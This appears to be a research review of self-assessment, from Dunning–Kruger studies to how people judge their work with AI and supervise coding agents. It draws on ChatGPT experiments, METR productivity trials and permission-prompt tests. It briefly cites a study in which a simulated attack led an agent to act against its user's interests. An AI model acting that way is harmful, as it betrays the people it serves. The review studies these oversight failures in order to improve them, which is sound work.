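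People always know whether they were right when ε is 0, and their impressions are no more accurate than a coin toss when it is 0.5. At 0.4, someone with 5 right answers out of 20 would, on average, count 9, because they would recognise 3 of their right answers and mistake 6 wrong ones for right. Someone with 15 right answers would count 11. The real difference of ten questions shrinks to two, and the prior then brings their estimates even closer together.

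Jansen and colleagues compared two versions of the model. In one, ε is the same for everybody, so any difference in overestimation comes from the prior and from mistakes that people at all levels make equally often. In the other, ε falls as the score rises, as the dual burden would predict. The versions differ mainly in their predictions for very low and very high scorers, and a chart that groups people into quarters hides these extremes. The researchers therefore repeated the logic and grammar studies online, using nearly the same questions and about 4,000 participants in each. After exclusions, they analysed 3,515 people for grammar and 3,543 for logic.

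The version with a changing ε fitted better in both studies, by far more than chance would produce. For grammar, the best-fitting ε fell from 0.45 for someone with no right answers to 0.35 for someone with 20. For logic, it fell from 0.50 to 0.35. The relationship between scores and estimates also curved in the way Gignac and Zajenkowski had looked for.

This is the best evidence for the dual burden, but the difference it supports is small. At the fitted values, someone with 5 right answers in logic misjudges about 46% of their answers, and someone with 15 right misjudges about 39%. Letting ε vary reduced the model's squared error by only 1% for grammar and 1.6% for logic. Even then, the model explains only about 9% of the variation in people's estimates of their grammar scores and less than 6% in logic, so most of the variation is unrelated to how well people did.

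Jansen and colleagues also inferred ε from people's estimates of their total score. They did not ask participants which answers they thought were right.

*The Dunning-Kruger Effect*, a conference poster by Coutinho, O'Sullivan and Abuelenien (2026), reports a study in which 383 undergraduates judged each of their answers on a 20-question English test. Low performers were highly confident in both their right and wrong answers, which the researchers take as support for the dual burden. But luck accounts for a larger share of weak students' right answers, which could produce the same result without any special lack of insight.

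In *Skill and self-knowledge* (2022), McIntosh and colleagues tested whether a dual burden, in which low skill also impairs self-knowledge, explains the Dunning–Kruger pattern. They used a puzzle task and published their plan before collecting data. Poor performers' confidence distinguished less well between their right and wrong answers, but no worse than their lower skill would predict. They were also less confident overall than good performers. Because these differences in confidence did not produce the Dunning–Kruger pattern, McIntosh and colleagues reject the dual burden as an explanation of it. According to PsyPost's *Study finds little evidence of the Dunning-Kruger effect in political knowledge*, Hall and Smith found that people who know little about politics also generally admit that they don't know much.

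For supervision, McIntosh's distinction between poor insight and poor skill matters less than it does for psychology, because the errors get through either way.

### The claim that the ablest are the most overconfident

*Talking the talk, not walking the walk* (Chris Dawson and David de Meza, *Psychological Review*, 2026) predicts that more able people will inflate their self-belief more, which sounds like the opposite of Kruger and Dunning's conclusion. The paper is mainly a theory of why overconfidence evolved. Overconfidence leads to harmful mistakes, but it harms able people less because they make fewer of them. High self-belief can therefore be a believable sign of ability, much as a heavy tail is a sign of health in a peacock because only a healthy one can carry it. As people compete to look able, everyone's self-belief becomes inflated.

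Dawson and de Meza describe how they tested this in *Why overconfidence so often leads to success in life* (2026), an article for general readers. They used data from one of the largest recent replications of Kruger and Dunning's experiments, with several thousand participants. The article doesn't name the replication, but the description fits Jansen and colleagues' studies. Sorting people by score makes the unlucky look overconfident, so Dawson and de Meza first sorted participants by how well they expected to have done. This avoids that distortion but creates another, because guesses are also partly random. If 1,000 people all score 12 and their guesses vary at random between 9 and 15, those who guessed highest will look the most overconfident. Dawson and de Meza therefore used a method that allows for randomness in both scores and guesses, and found that people with high expectations performed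 better and were also more overconfident.

This finding is compatible with Kruger and Dunning's, as Jansen and colleagues' published figures for grammar show. The average score was 10.2 and the average estimate was 12.5, and the fit of their model implies a correlation of about .3 between the two. The table uses these figures to show what to expect, on average, from people one standard deviation above or below the mean, first by score and then by estimate.

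| Group | Score | Estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low scorers | 6.8 | 11.3 | 4.6 |
| High scorers | 13.6 | 13.6 | 0.1 |
| People with low estimates | 9.2 | 8.6 | −0.6 |
| People with high estimates | 11.2 | 16.4 | 5.2 |

Low scorers overestimate themselves more than high scorers do, as Kruger and Dunning found. People with high self-estimates score somewhat better than people with low ones but overestimate themselves far more, as Dawson and de Meza found. When self-estimates and scores are only weakly related, both findings will usually hold for the same group of people. The table's numbers aren't corrected for luck, but a correction would have to change them a great deal to make either finding false here.

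A University of Bath press statement goes further and says that the most able people are the most overconfident. This conflicts with Jansen and colleagues, and which is right depends on how much of a test score is luck. In the grammar data, people who got one more question right estimated their score about a third of a question higher, on average. Correcting the scores for luck makes that increase larger, but overestimation grows with ability only if estimates rise by more than one question for each extra question of real ability. Luck would have to account for about two-thirds of the variance in scores for that to happen. It would account for about 40% if the 20 questions were equally hard, and less if they varied in difficulty. On these figures, less able people still overestimate themselves more, although the difference is smaller than the raw scores suggest. A dataset with noisier scores,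 or with estimates that follow scores more closely, could show the opposite.

Dawson and de Meza's point about luck also applies to the bend on which Jansen and colleagues base their case. In Jansen and colleagues' second model, ε depends on a person's score, the closest available stand-in for ability. Among people who know very little, much of the difference between a score of 3 and a score of 6 comes from guessing, so their estimates couldn't follow their scores even if their insight were as good as anyone's. That would flatten the line at the low end, as a higher ε does. The model accounts for guessing in how people interpret their own answers, but it still treats a person who scored 3 through bad luck as less able than one who scored 6. Giving the same people a second test would help to show how much of the flattening comes from luck, because luck on the first test would not carry over.

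### Whom to check

If the dual burden is right, the least skilled users most need checking, and they won't identify themselves. A help button or an optional tutorial would mostly reach people who already suspect they need it. Designers would have to identify weak supervisors by what they do, for example whether they notice a wrong total in a spreadsheet.

If Krueger and Mueller are right, skilled users' judgments of their own competence are about as uninformative as those of unskilled users. It would then make more sense to decide on checks by the job than by the user, and to be careful with jobs that feel easy, because everyone is most confident about those. Unskilled users would still make more errors and need more help, but there would be no reason to warn them in particular about overconfidence.

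Dawson and de Meza's results suggest checking people who rate themselves highly. Confident users may be somewhat better than others but still much less competent than they believe. Experienced developers need checking too, because they are more likely to let an agent work on something important without approval, and even a small overestimate of their own competence can then lead to serious harm.

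Their theory also gives a reason to trust a self-rating in a settings menu less than confidence in general. Dawson argues in the University of Bath's *Why evolution made us overconfident* that self-belief carries information because inflated beliefs have harmful consequences, without which everybody could exaggerate freely. Ticking a box marked "expert" has no immediate downside. If the agent then leaves a defect that goes unnoticed, it may not affect the user for months, or it may affect someone else instead.

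A product has users' claims about their ability but no direct measure of it, so the lower half of the table applies. In the grammar study, people with high estimates thought they had got nearly eight more questions right than people with low estimates thought they had, but their actual scores were only two questions higher. All of these figures come from people working without AI, and using AI may itself change how people judge their performance.

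Even a short test would measure ability better than the user's own estimate. If 40% of the variance in scores on a 20-question test is luck, the scores still correlate with real ability at about .77, whereas people's own estimates in the grammar study would correlate with real ability at about .38. But because luck affects test scores too, a product that relies on a single short test will fail some users near the pass mark who were unlucky and pass others who guessed well.

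## Does using AI distort people's judgment of their own performance?

People who do a task with a chatbot overestimate how well they did, but so do people who work alone, and it is harder to show that AI makes the error larger. In the best-known experiments on this, ChatGPT clearly improved people's results. The researchers also concluded that it leaves nearly everyone overconfident and removes the Dunning–Kruger pattern, in which low scorers overestimate themselves more than high scorers do. But in their second study, people without AI overestimated themselves just as much, and the pattern was still present among people with AI.

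### Logic problems with ChatGPT

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues gave 246 people the 20 law-school logic problems that Jansen and colleagues had used (*Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, 2024; published in *Computers in Human Behavior*, February 2026). Participants had to consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) before answering. They rated their confidence in each answer and guessed at the end how many they had got right.

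Participants who used AI averaged 13.0 right answers, about 3.5 more than Jansen and colleagues' participants, who worked without it. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.65 over 100 runs, slightly better than the typical AI user. The AI users guessed they had got 16.5 right, an overestimate of 3.5, which the paper rounds to four.

The first study had no unaided group of its own and gave people no incentive to guess carefully. The second study included 245 people with ChatGPT and 207 without, all of whom expected a 50 pence bonus if their guess was close.

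| Second study | Right answers: actual | Right answers: guessed | Overestimate | Wrong answers: actual | Wrong answers: guessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With ChatGPT | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 2.9 |
| Without AI | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 | 10.3 | 6.4 |

ChatGPT raised people's scores and their guesses of those scores by almost the same amount, so the overestimate barely changed. This comparison is fairer than the one with Jansen and colleagues' older sample, and it is evidence against the idea that AI makes people overestimate their results more than usual.

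People with ChatGPT underestimated their errors by a larger factor, making about 2.3 for every one they thought they had made, compared with 1.6 for people without it. Someone who thinks three of 20 answers are wrong has less reason to recheck their work than someone who thinks six are.

ChatGPT users' confidence averaged 86 out of 100 for right answers and 83 for wrong ones, so it would not have helped them much to find the errors. The area under the type 2 ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance, averaged 0.62 with ChatGPT and 0.61 without. Lena, the realistic reviewer in the earlier example, had an area of 0.76. Metacognitive sensitivity was therefore about as poor with ChatGPT as without it.

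### Did the Dunning–Kruger pattern disappear?

In the first study, the 110 lowest scorers averaged 10.8 and guessed 15.3 on average, which is 4.5 too high. The 22 top scorers all scored 16 and guessed 17.7 on average, only 1.7 too high. The second study also found a larger overestimate among low scorers. Both studies therefore still show the Dunning–Kruger pattern, if the term means only that low scorers overestimate themselves more, whatever the cause.

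What disappeared was a feature of the statistical model that Fernandes and colleagues fitted to the data, partly to deal with regression to the mean. The model gives each person a skill level θ. The share of questions they can expect to get right is Φ(θ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, a function that turns any number into a proportion between 0 and 1. The share they believe they got right is

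Φ((θ + b)/σ)

Here b is a bias that everyone in the group shares, and σ controls how closely beliefs follow skill. When σ is 1, b shifts everyone's belief by the same amount on the scale of θ. When σ is larger, beliefs cluster towards the middle, so weak performers guess too high and strong ones may guess too low. Fernandes and colleagues call σ "metacognitive noise" and count a Dunning–Kruger effect as present only if b is above 0 and σ is above 1.

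The best estimates were b = 0.23 and σ = 1.78 for Jansen and colleagues' unaided participants, and b = 0.45 and σ = 1.01 for ChatGPT users. Putting these values into the formula gives the guesses the model implies.

| Score a person can expect | Guess without AI | Guess with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.0 | 8.2 |
| 10 | 11.0 | 13.4 |
| 15 | 13.9 | 17.3 |

Weak performers judge themselves no better with ChatGPT than without it, while strong performers no longer underestimate themselves. Few ChatGPT users scored near 5, so the top row is partly extrapolation. The contrast was smaller in the second study, with σ at 1.13 for ChatGPT users and 1.53 for the others, and the 95% intervals overlap.

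Skill might also seem to matter less when everyone uses the same chatbot because their scores cluster. More than half of the participants in the first study scored 14, 15 or 16, and nobody scored higher. A score that mostly reflects which problems ChatGPT can solve doesn't separate skilled from unskilled people very well. Fernandes and colleagues accept that ChatGPT may have made people equally skilled but left them unaware of how they did, without removing the cause of the effect. The correlations between people's guesses and their scores were .32 and .34, about as weak as in research without AI.

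### People who say they understand AI

Fernandes and colleagues found a weak tendency for people with higher AI literacy to judge their own results with AI less accurately. They measured AI literacy with SNAIL, a questionnaire in which people rate themselves on 31 statements about what they can do or explain. It has separate scores for technical understanding, critical appraisal and practical application.

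People who claimed more technical understanding were more confident and overestimated their scores more, but they did not score any better. Claimed understanding correlated with overestimation at .21 in the first study and .20 among ChatGPT users in the second. Practical application had no reliable link with overestimation, and critical appraisal had a slight one in the second study only.

Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, overstates the result in saying that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence", as quoted in Aalto University's announcement, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*. A correlation of .2 accounts for about 4% of the differences between people, and nobody in the studies received any teaching about AI. The literacy questionnaire is also a self-assessment. People who rate themselves generously will tend to do so both when asked about neural networks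 and when asked about their test score, which could produce the whole correlation even if real knowledge of AI made no difference. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge that people with limited knowledge may overrate their own AI literacy.

Either way, a product has little reason to relax its checks for users who say they understand the technology. In these studies, those users had higher expectations than other users but got the same results.

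### Where the confidence comes from

People working alone get hints from the work itself about how they are doing, such as a failed first attempt or, as Eva and Regehr observed, taking longer on questions they get wrong. A chatbot answers just as fluently when it is wrong as when the question is easy, so a person who relies on it may lose those hints. Aalto University gives roughly this explanation in its announcement. According to the university, most participants rarely prompted ChatGPT more than once per question, and this shallow engagement may have left them with few cues for judging their own accuracy.

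Some of the data fit this explanation. In the first study, 59% of participants said they relied heavily on the chatbot, often by pasting in the question and taking the answer. Other results fit less well. If ChatGPT removed the cues that an answer is doubtful, its users' confidence should have separated right answers from wrong ones less well than unaided people's did, but it did not. The 31 participants who described working with ChatGPT as a partner, and who were presumably more engaged, overestimated their scores by 5.1, compared with 3.8 for those who relied on it heavily. This comparison proves little, because the group was small and participants chose their own way of working. None of these studies varied how much effort people put in, so the explanation remains a guess.

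Much of the participants' apparent overconfidence may simply have come from overestimating ChatGPT. After the test, they thought ChatGPT alone would have solved 17 or 18 of the problems, but it solved fewer than 14. Anyone who believed this and took most of their answers from ChatGPT would guess that they had scored about 17 themselves. The participants also overestimated their own unaided ability, but by less. They thought they would have solved 11.6 problems without AI, about two more than the unaided groups did.

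A mistaken belief about a tool should be easier to correct than a mistaken belief about oneself. In Spitzer and Holstein's *Believing vs. Achieving* (2026), 240 people decided, case by case, whether to classify someone's income themselves or hand the case to an AI. They tended to rate the AI's ability higher on particular cases than in general, but information about how well it performed on different kinds of case removed that tendency. Their general beliefs about their own ability kept shaping their judgments of single cases, whatever information they received. Better information also changed what people delegated more than it changed how well they and the AI did together. Telling users how often an agent fails at a given kind of job is therefore worth doing, but it may not teach them to recognize when a job is beyond their own ability.

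In *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, Koch (2026), an independent researcher, combines these and other findings into a single account. Koch argues that AI can improve the quality of a person's output much more than their understanding, although the two usually change together. People then judge themselves by the output, so their calibration stays poor or gets worse. Koch therefore considers it too crude to say that AI amplifies the Dunning–Kruger effect.

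There is good experimental evidence of a gap between what people produce with AI and what they understand. Koch cites a field experiment in which nearly 1,000 students practised mathematics, some with a tutor based on GPT-4. Students who used the plain version of the tutor scored 48% higher in practice than students without it, but 17% lower on a later test without AI. A version designed to protect learning largely avoided this drop.

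An AI can also change how confident its users are. In a randomised experiment that Koch describes, people's confidence in their own judgments rose or fell with the confidence an AI expressed, and the effect lasted after the AI was gone. In another experiment, with 301 participants, longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling which were right. Koch suggests that people also mistake a fluent explanation for their own understanding, but the experiment measured their confidence in the AI's answers, not in their own understanding.

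The account's central step, that people think better of themselves because the output looks good, is also conjecture. To test it, researchers would need to give people outputs that are equally correct but differ in polish, then ask them to rate their own ability. The second ChatGPT study is evidence against the claim that calibration gets worse, at least for people's estimates of their total score. Koch calls the paper a conceptual synthesis and lists predictions for others to test, including that explanations will improve calibration if they reveal where the user's reasoning differs from the AI's.

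### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

People can also misjudge how AI affects their speed. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

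Beforehand, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but it had actually increased it by 19%. Experts' predictions were even further off, with economists predicting a cut of 39% and machine-learning researchers one of 38%.

The trial was small, and the 95% interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%. But even if the slowdown was only 2%, the developers' belief was far too optimistic. They had recorded the times themselves, so their own figures contradicted that belief. But they never saw the same task done both with and without AI. A developer who finishes a task in two hours with AI can only imagine how long it would have taken without it. After about 15 tasks each, the group's estimate had barely moved from its original forecast.

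The slowdown is out of date. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new ones took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speedup. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even when paid $50 an hour, and 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. Those who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

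In early 2025, developers who felt that AI made them faster were usually wrong, at least when they were experts working on large projects they knew well. Developers who feel faster now may usually be right, because the tools have improved. That wouldn't make them better judges of their own speed, since their belief could hardly respond to evidence and still become true by luck.

Developers seem to have some idea of which tasks suit AI. The blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the later data and estimated a speed-up of 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall. If that holds up, developers can partly rank their tasks by how much AI will help, even when they are wrong about the size of the benefit, much as students can partly tell which exam answers to revisit.

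Reported gains have grown much larger. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group. METR weakly favours the explanation that its staff were more realistic because they knew about the earlier trial, though they may have overcorrected. Seven respondents put their gain at ten times or more on at least two questions. METR was able to check public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

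As far as METR knew in May 2026, nobody had repeated the comparison between people's believed and actual performance with current tools. METR's other studies measured different things. METR (2026) used an AI model to estimate how long the jobs in 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven staff members would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times, which METR treats as a soft upper limit on the real gain. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) found that people using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight hours, but no one in that pilot worked without AI.

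### From using AI to judging its work

Developers who misjudge their speed with AI may still be able to catch an agent's mistakes. A developer could even be slower with AI because they check its work carefully. Scores on the logic problems also don't separate the ability to catch the AI's errors from the ability to recognize its correct answers. Participants lost a point when they accepted a wrong answer from ChatGPT, but also when they overruled a right one.

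*The Illusion of Knowing* (Liao, Chuan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to supervision because it examines how well people assess the accuracy of AI-generated information about cancer. The study had 506 participants and two waves of data collection. Low performers overestimated their ability to do this, while high performers underestimated it. The strength of this relationship depended on how much people knew about cancer.

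The Dunning–Kruger pattern therefore appeared in full when people judged what an AI had written. If the chatbot evened out people's scores in the ChatGPT studies, that would explain the contrast, since people made these judgments without a chatbot. As in the older dispute over its cause, the pattern alone doesn't establish that weak judges have less insight, but it does suggest that people who are bad at spotting an AI's false statements often don't realize they are bad at it.

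Even this is easier than supervising an agent, because the participants knew there was something to judge. An agent's user often gets no sign that there is, and has to act before a bad step takes effect.

Older results are also a poor guide to how accurately people will judge their performance with newer models. GPT-4o got about a third of the logic problems wrong. If its successor gets only one in 20 wrong, a user who still guesses 17 correct answers out of 20 will seem to underestimate their performance, even though their self-knowledge hasn't changed. They may also be less likely to find the remaining error, since 19 correct answers give them little reason to look for it.

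## Do people notice when they are failing to supervise an agent?

People who miss a fault in an agent's work are usually confident that the work is sound. They seem to know more about how carefully they checked than about whether the check could have found the fault. The best evidence for this comes from a small experiment with programmers. There is much more data on how people answer permission prompts, but it comes from a company that sells a coding agent and doesn't include people's own views of how well they supervised.

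### Code that passed its checks

For *Looks Fine to Me*, researchers at the National University of Singapore and the MIT Media Lab gave 36 people six short Python programming tasks and a coding agent that wrote the code. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it failed the task's automatic checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, it passed the checks but contained a silent defect. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The code had to pass the checks before they could move on, but the instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functions.

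One task was to work out each member's balance from a list of charges, refunds and cancellations. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should then be zero, but rerunning the supplied example might not.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 tasks that had a usable result. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they didn't fix it (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

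They had rarely skipped checking altogether. The researchers reconstructed what participants did in each task, and their counts show where the checking broke down.

| How the task ended | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| The participant relied on the supplied checks alone | 6 |
| The participant checked further, but only in a generic way, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| The participant tested for a plausible problem, but not the one in the code | 5 |
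| The participant's test exposed the defect, but the participant didn't recognise it | 5 |
| The participant recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |
| The participant fixed the defect | 28 |

The most common failure was a check that was unlikely to expose the defect, such as asking the agent to "check" its own code. The developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues relied on similarly weak evidence when they reviewed finished work. Several judged the work by the agent's plan, assuming the agent had followed it.

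In four of the 43 failures, the participant knew something was wrong. Even if all four were confident submissions, that leaves at least 30 tasks in which the participant confidently handed in work with a defect they hadn't recognised.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone on repairs, so five more minutes of checking might not have been enough to catch the defect. But participants also spent a larger share of the successful tasks without typing (62%, compared with 43%), possibly reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart rate didn't reliably distinguish success from failure.

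### Which self-judgments carried information

Participants' ratings of their own Python skill predicted whether they would catch silent defects. Beginners caught 16.7% of them, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, who caught about two defects out of 12 and eight out of 14, respectively. The correlation was .34, close to the average of .29 that Zell and Krizan found between self-ratings and performance in general. With 36 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about .6.

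The skill question was fairly concrete, which may have helped. Beginners were people who could read and write simple scripts, and advanced programmers were people who could comfortably write complex programs. This question is easier to answer honestly than whether one is good at supervising AI.

People who often handed multistep tasks to AI were no more thorough and caught no more defects than people who seldom did. The sample was small enough to hide a modest benefit, but the result doesn't justify treating long use as proof of competence in a product. Much of that experience probably consisted of accepting work that was fine or seemed fine.

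Participants' confidence in the finished code barely depended on whether they had fixed its silent defect. In the first round of three tasks, it averaged 4.30 out of 5 when they had and 4.12 when they had not. It also barely reflected how hard a defect was to find. In one task, the code was supposed to merge overlapping class times but also merged classes that followed one another. Only one participant in 12 fixed this, yet average confidence was 4.08. In the refund task, nine out of 12 fixed the defect, and average confidence was 4.50.

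The researchers add that less experienced programmers were not correspondingly less confident in their results, even though they had described themselves as less skilled. They had some idea of their limits but apparently made little use of it when they judged a particular piece of code. A product could remind users of those limits, for example by asking before the job starts whether they could write the code themselves.

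Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative, provided that each person was compared only with themselves. They gave these ratings, from 1 to 5, after every task. Participants who generally gave high ratings did not spend more time or run more tests than those who gave low ones. But when participants rated themselves above their own usual level, they had typically spent more time and run more tests. Sixteen participants caught one of their two silent defects and missed the other. On average, they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they caught the defect. Ten of them rated themselves higher on that task, and only one rated themselves lower.

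People gave these ratings after the task, so finding a defect may have made them feel thorough. Researchers would have to ask people partway through, before they had found anything, to learn whether feeling careless can serve as a warning. If it can, "Did you check this less carefully than usual?" would be a better question to ask a user than "Are you confident in this?"

### After feedback and after a visible failure

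After the first round, the researchers showed participants how their three solutions had done. In the second round, participants fixed 18 of 35 silent defects, up from 10 of 36. They went beyond the supplied checks about as often as before, in just over 90% of tasks, but their checks led to the defect more often. They recognised the defect in 54% of tasks, up from 31%. One participant said that failing a task they thought they had done well made them suspect "a trap in the questions".

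Every participant saw their results, so there is no comparison group to show how much of the improvement came from practice. People also suspect a trap more readily in an experiment than at work, where the next 50 jobs may contain none.

Participants fixed 28% of the defects in the silent-defect tasks in the first round and 51% in the second, while their average confidence on those tasks hardly changed, from 4.17 to 4.09. The better checking matters more for supervision than the unchanged confidence. But people who feel equally sure in both rounds can't use their confidence to decide when to ask for help.

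A visible failure may also make people more careful, though perhaps not for long. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came directly after a task that had failed its checks, but in only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The researchers suggest that a single success may have restored people's trust in the agent.

The evidence for this is thin. The 11 cases came from just six people, as the researchers acknowledge, and the drop is larger than a temporary effect would explain. Participants caught about four in ten silent defects when no visible failure had come earlier in the round. If the failure had only made them more careful for a while, their success rate should have returned to about that level as the effect wore off, but they caught only one in 11. Those six people may have been weaker programmers, or unlucky.

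### When people are asked directly

Participants in this experiment had to decide for themselves what to question. Other researchers have asked people directly whether a piece of an AI's work is correct, and people still miss many of the errors.

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) reports an experiment with 86 Python programmers. Each programmer saw ten short functions with AI-written assertions, which are lines of code that raise an error if a function's result doesn't meet a stated condition. The programmers accurately judged 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, so they accepted about half of the incorrect assertions. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both correct and incorrect assertions.

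Plain-English explanations did not improve these judgments overall. Poor explanations, which misdescribed the assertion or left something out, led to less accurate judgments than good ones. They also raised confidence to 4.25, from 3.99 with no explanation. A user who asks an agent to explain doubtful work may therefore become more confident without judging the work more accurately.

How a product displays the agent's work can have a similar effect. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology company to review answers an agent had found by browsing the web. For half the answers, reviewers saw the usual log of steps and screenshots. For the rest, they also saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with a green tick beside each requirement the agent had assessed as met.

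The new display made reviewers somewhat faster, but their accuracy was nearly the same, at 77% compared with 73%. The published figures imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The new display did change how sure they were of the answers they accepted.

| Average confidence in accepted answers, out of 7 | Answer was right | Answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Usual log | 5.05 | 3.64 |
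| Log with requirements and assumptions | 4.71 | 4.82 |

With the usual log, reviewers had doubts about many of the wrong answers they let through, so sending doubtful cases to a colleague might have caught some of them. With the new display, they were just as sure of the wrong answers as of the right ones. The ticks may be part of the reason, since the display ticked requirements that the agent had wrongly judged to be met. With 12 reviewers, the true increase in confidence could be anywhere from almost nothing to very large. If the increase is real, people's ability to notice their own failures depends partly on the display, and a tidier display can weaken it.

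Feeling generally prepared for trouble doesn't help much either. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with 303 people, 75.3% felt confident that they could perceive risks from AI, but only 8.6% noticed a simulated attack that made their agent act against their interests.

### One dangerous command among many prompts

In August 2026, Anthropic published the largest test so far of how people respond to permission prompts. Through a research company, it hired 1,053 testers to work with its coding agent, Claude Code, in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured. Once in each session, the study replaced the text of an ordinary prompt with a clearly dangerous command. If a tester approved it, the approval was recorded but had no other effect.

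Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The proportion was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The artificial setting could have biased the result in either direction. Testers had no files or customers of their own to lose, so they had less reason to read each prompt than a developer at work. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest from the start, and the fall from 17% to 5% would exaggerate the effect of a long session.

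Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It published the figures when announcing that an automated check would replace most approval prompts by default, which lets its agent work longer without interruption. The figures may still be right, but the company chose what to test and report, and it doesn't say how skilled the testers were. Willison wanted more independent confirmation of the company's claims about resisting attacks, but he found it easy to believe that constant requests for approval lead people to click unsafely.

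The 13.6% is therefore not an estimate of how many dangerous commands developers stop in their own projects, but it does show that a large majority of people can approve an obviously dangerous command when it arrives among routine ones. Even if people stopped such commands three times as often in their own projects, they would still miss more than half.

Anthropic's data on ordinary use are more natural but harder to interpret. The company takes the 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts as a sign that many users approve by reflex, but the figure alone can't show that, because a perfect supervisor would also approve 97 out of 100 requests if 97 were harmless. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving rather than growing trust. An approval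 rate can't show which of these reasons applies either.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes before starting a job, so they probably don't just approve whatever appears on the screen. They can understand a plan and have opinions about it, whereas a prompt often shows a single line of code. But people also reject plans because they have changed their minds or would prefer a different approach, so the gap between 3% and 39% doesn't measure how much more carefully they read plans.

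A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses approval prompts. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and the share rises with experience. Digital Watch reports that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so some of them have probably changed how they supervise rather than stopped supervising.

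### Lack of skill and lack of attention

Someone who approves a dangerous command may not have read it, or may have read it without understanding it. More knowledge would help only in the second case. In the first, the person would need to read the command.

Fatigue is a natural explanation for the drop in refusals over Anthropic's sessions, because people don't forget what commands do within an hour or two. It explains less well why about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. Some may not have recognised the danger. Others may have been used to approving commands without checking them in their own work, or assumed that nothing in a test environment could do harm.

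Skill probably matters more for users who aren't programmers. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that many coding tools show the raw text of a command, which technical users can judge but others typically can't. A bookkeeper may read every prompt carefully and still be guessing about whether to approve it.

Sometimes the product doesn't give even a skilled, attentive user the information they need to supervise the agent. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, often because the alternative was hundreds of prompts. In 31, including a few of those 80, the prompt didn't reveal what the command would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine,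 but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains.

Anthropic's experiment can't show whether people know they are failing, because it didn't measure how well testers thought they were doing. Testers didn't say beforehand how many dangerous commands they expected to catch, or afterwards how carefully they had read. A tester who approved a dangerous command might have said they read everything, or might have admitted they had stopped looking.

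Many people admit that they fail to supervise their agents. Before a trial of a new permission system, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) asked 16 users of AI agents about their habits. Only three said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away. In interviews before the main experiment in *Looks Fine to Me*, one regular AI user said that failing to check was a problem of discipline, not awareness. Another said that when they were really busy, they might not even realise they were failing to check.

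People can therefore often tell that they haven't checked an agent's work, at least when someone asks. They have more trouble telling that a check they did make was useless. A programmer who reran the example in the refund task remembered checking and had no sign that the check hadn't tested what mattered. Product designers could reasonably ask users whether they have read something and believe those who say no, but have less reason to believe users who say they have reviewed the work and found it correct.

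### Overconfidence after weeks of success

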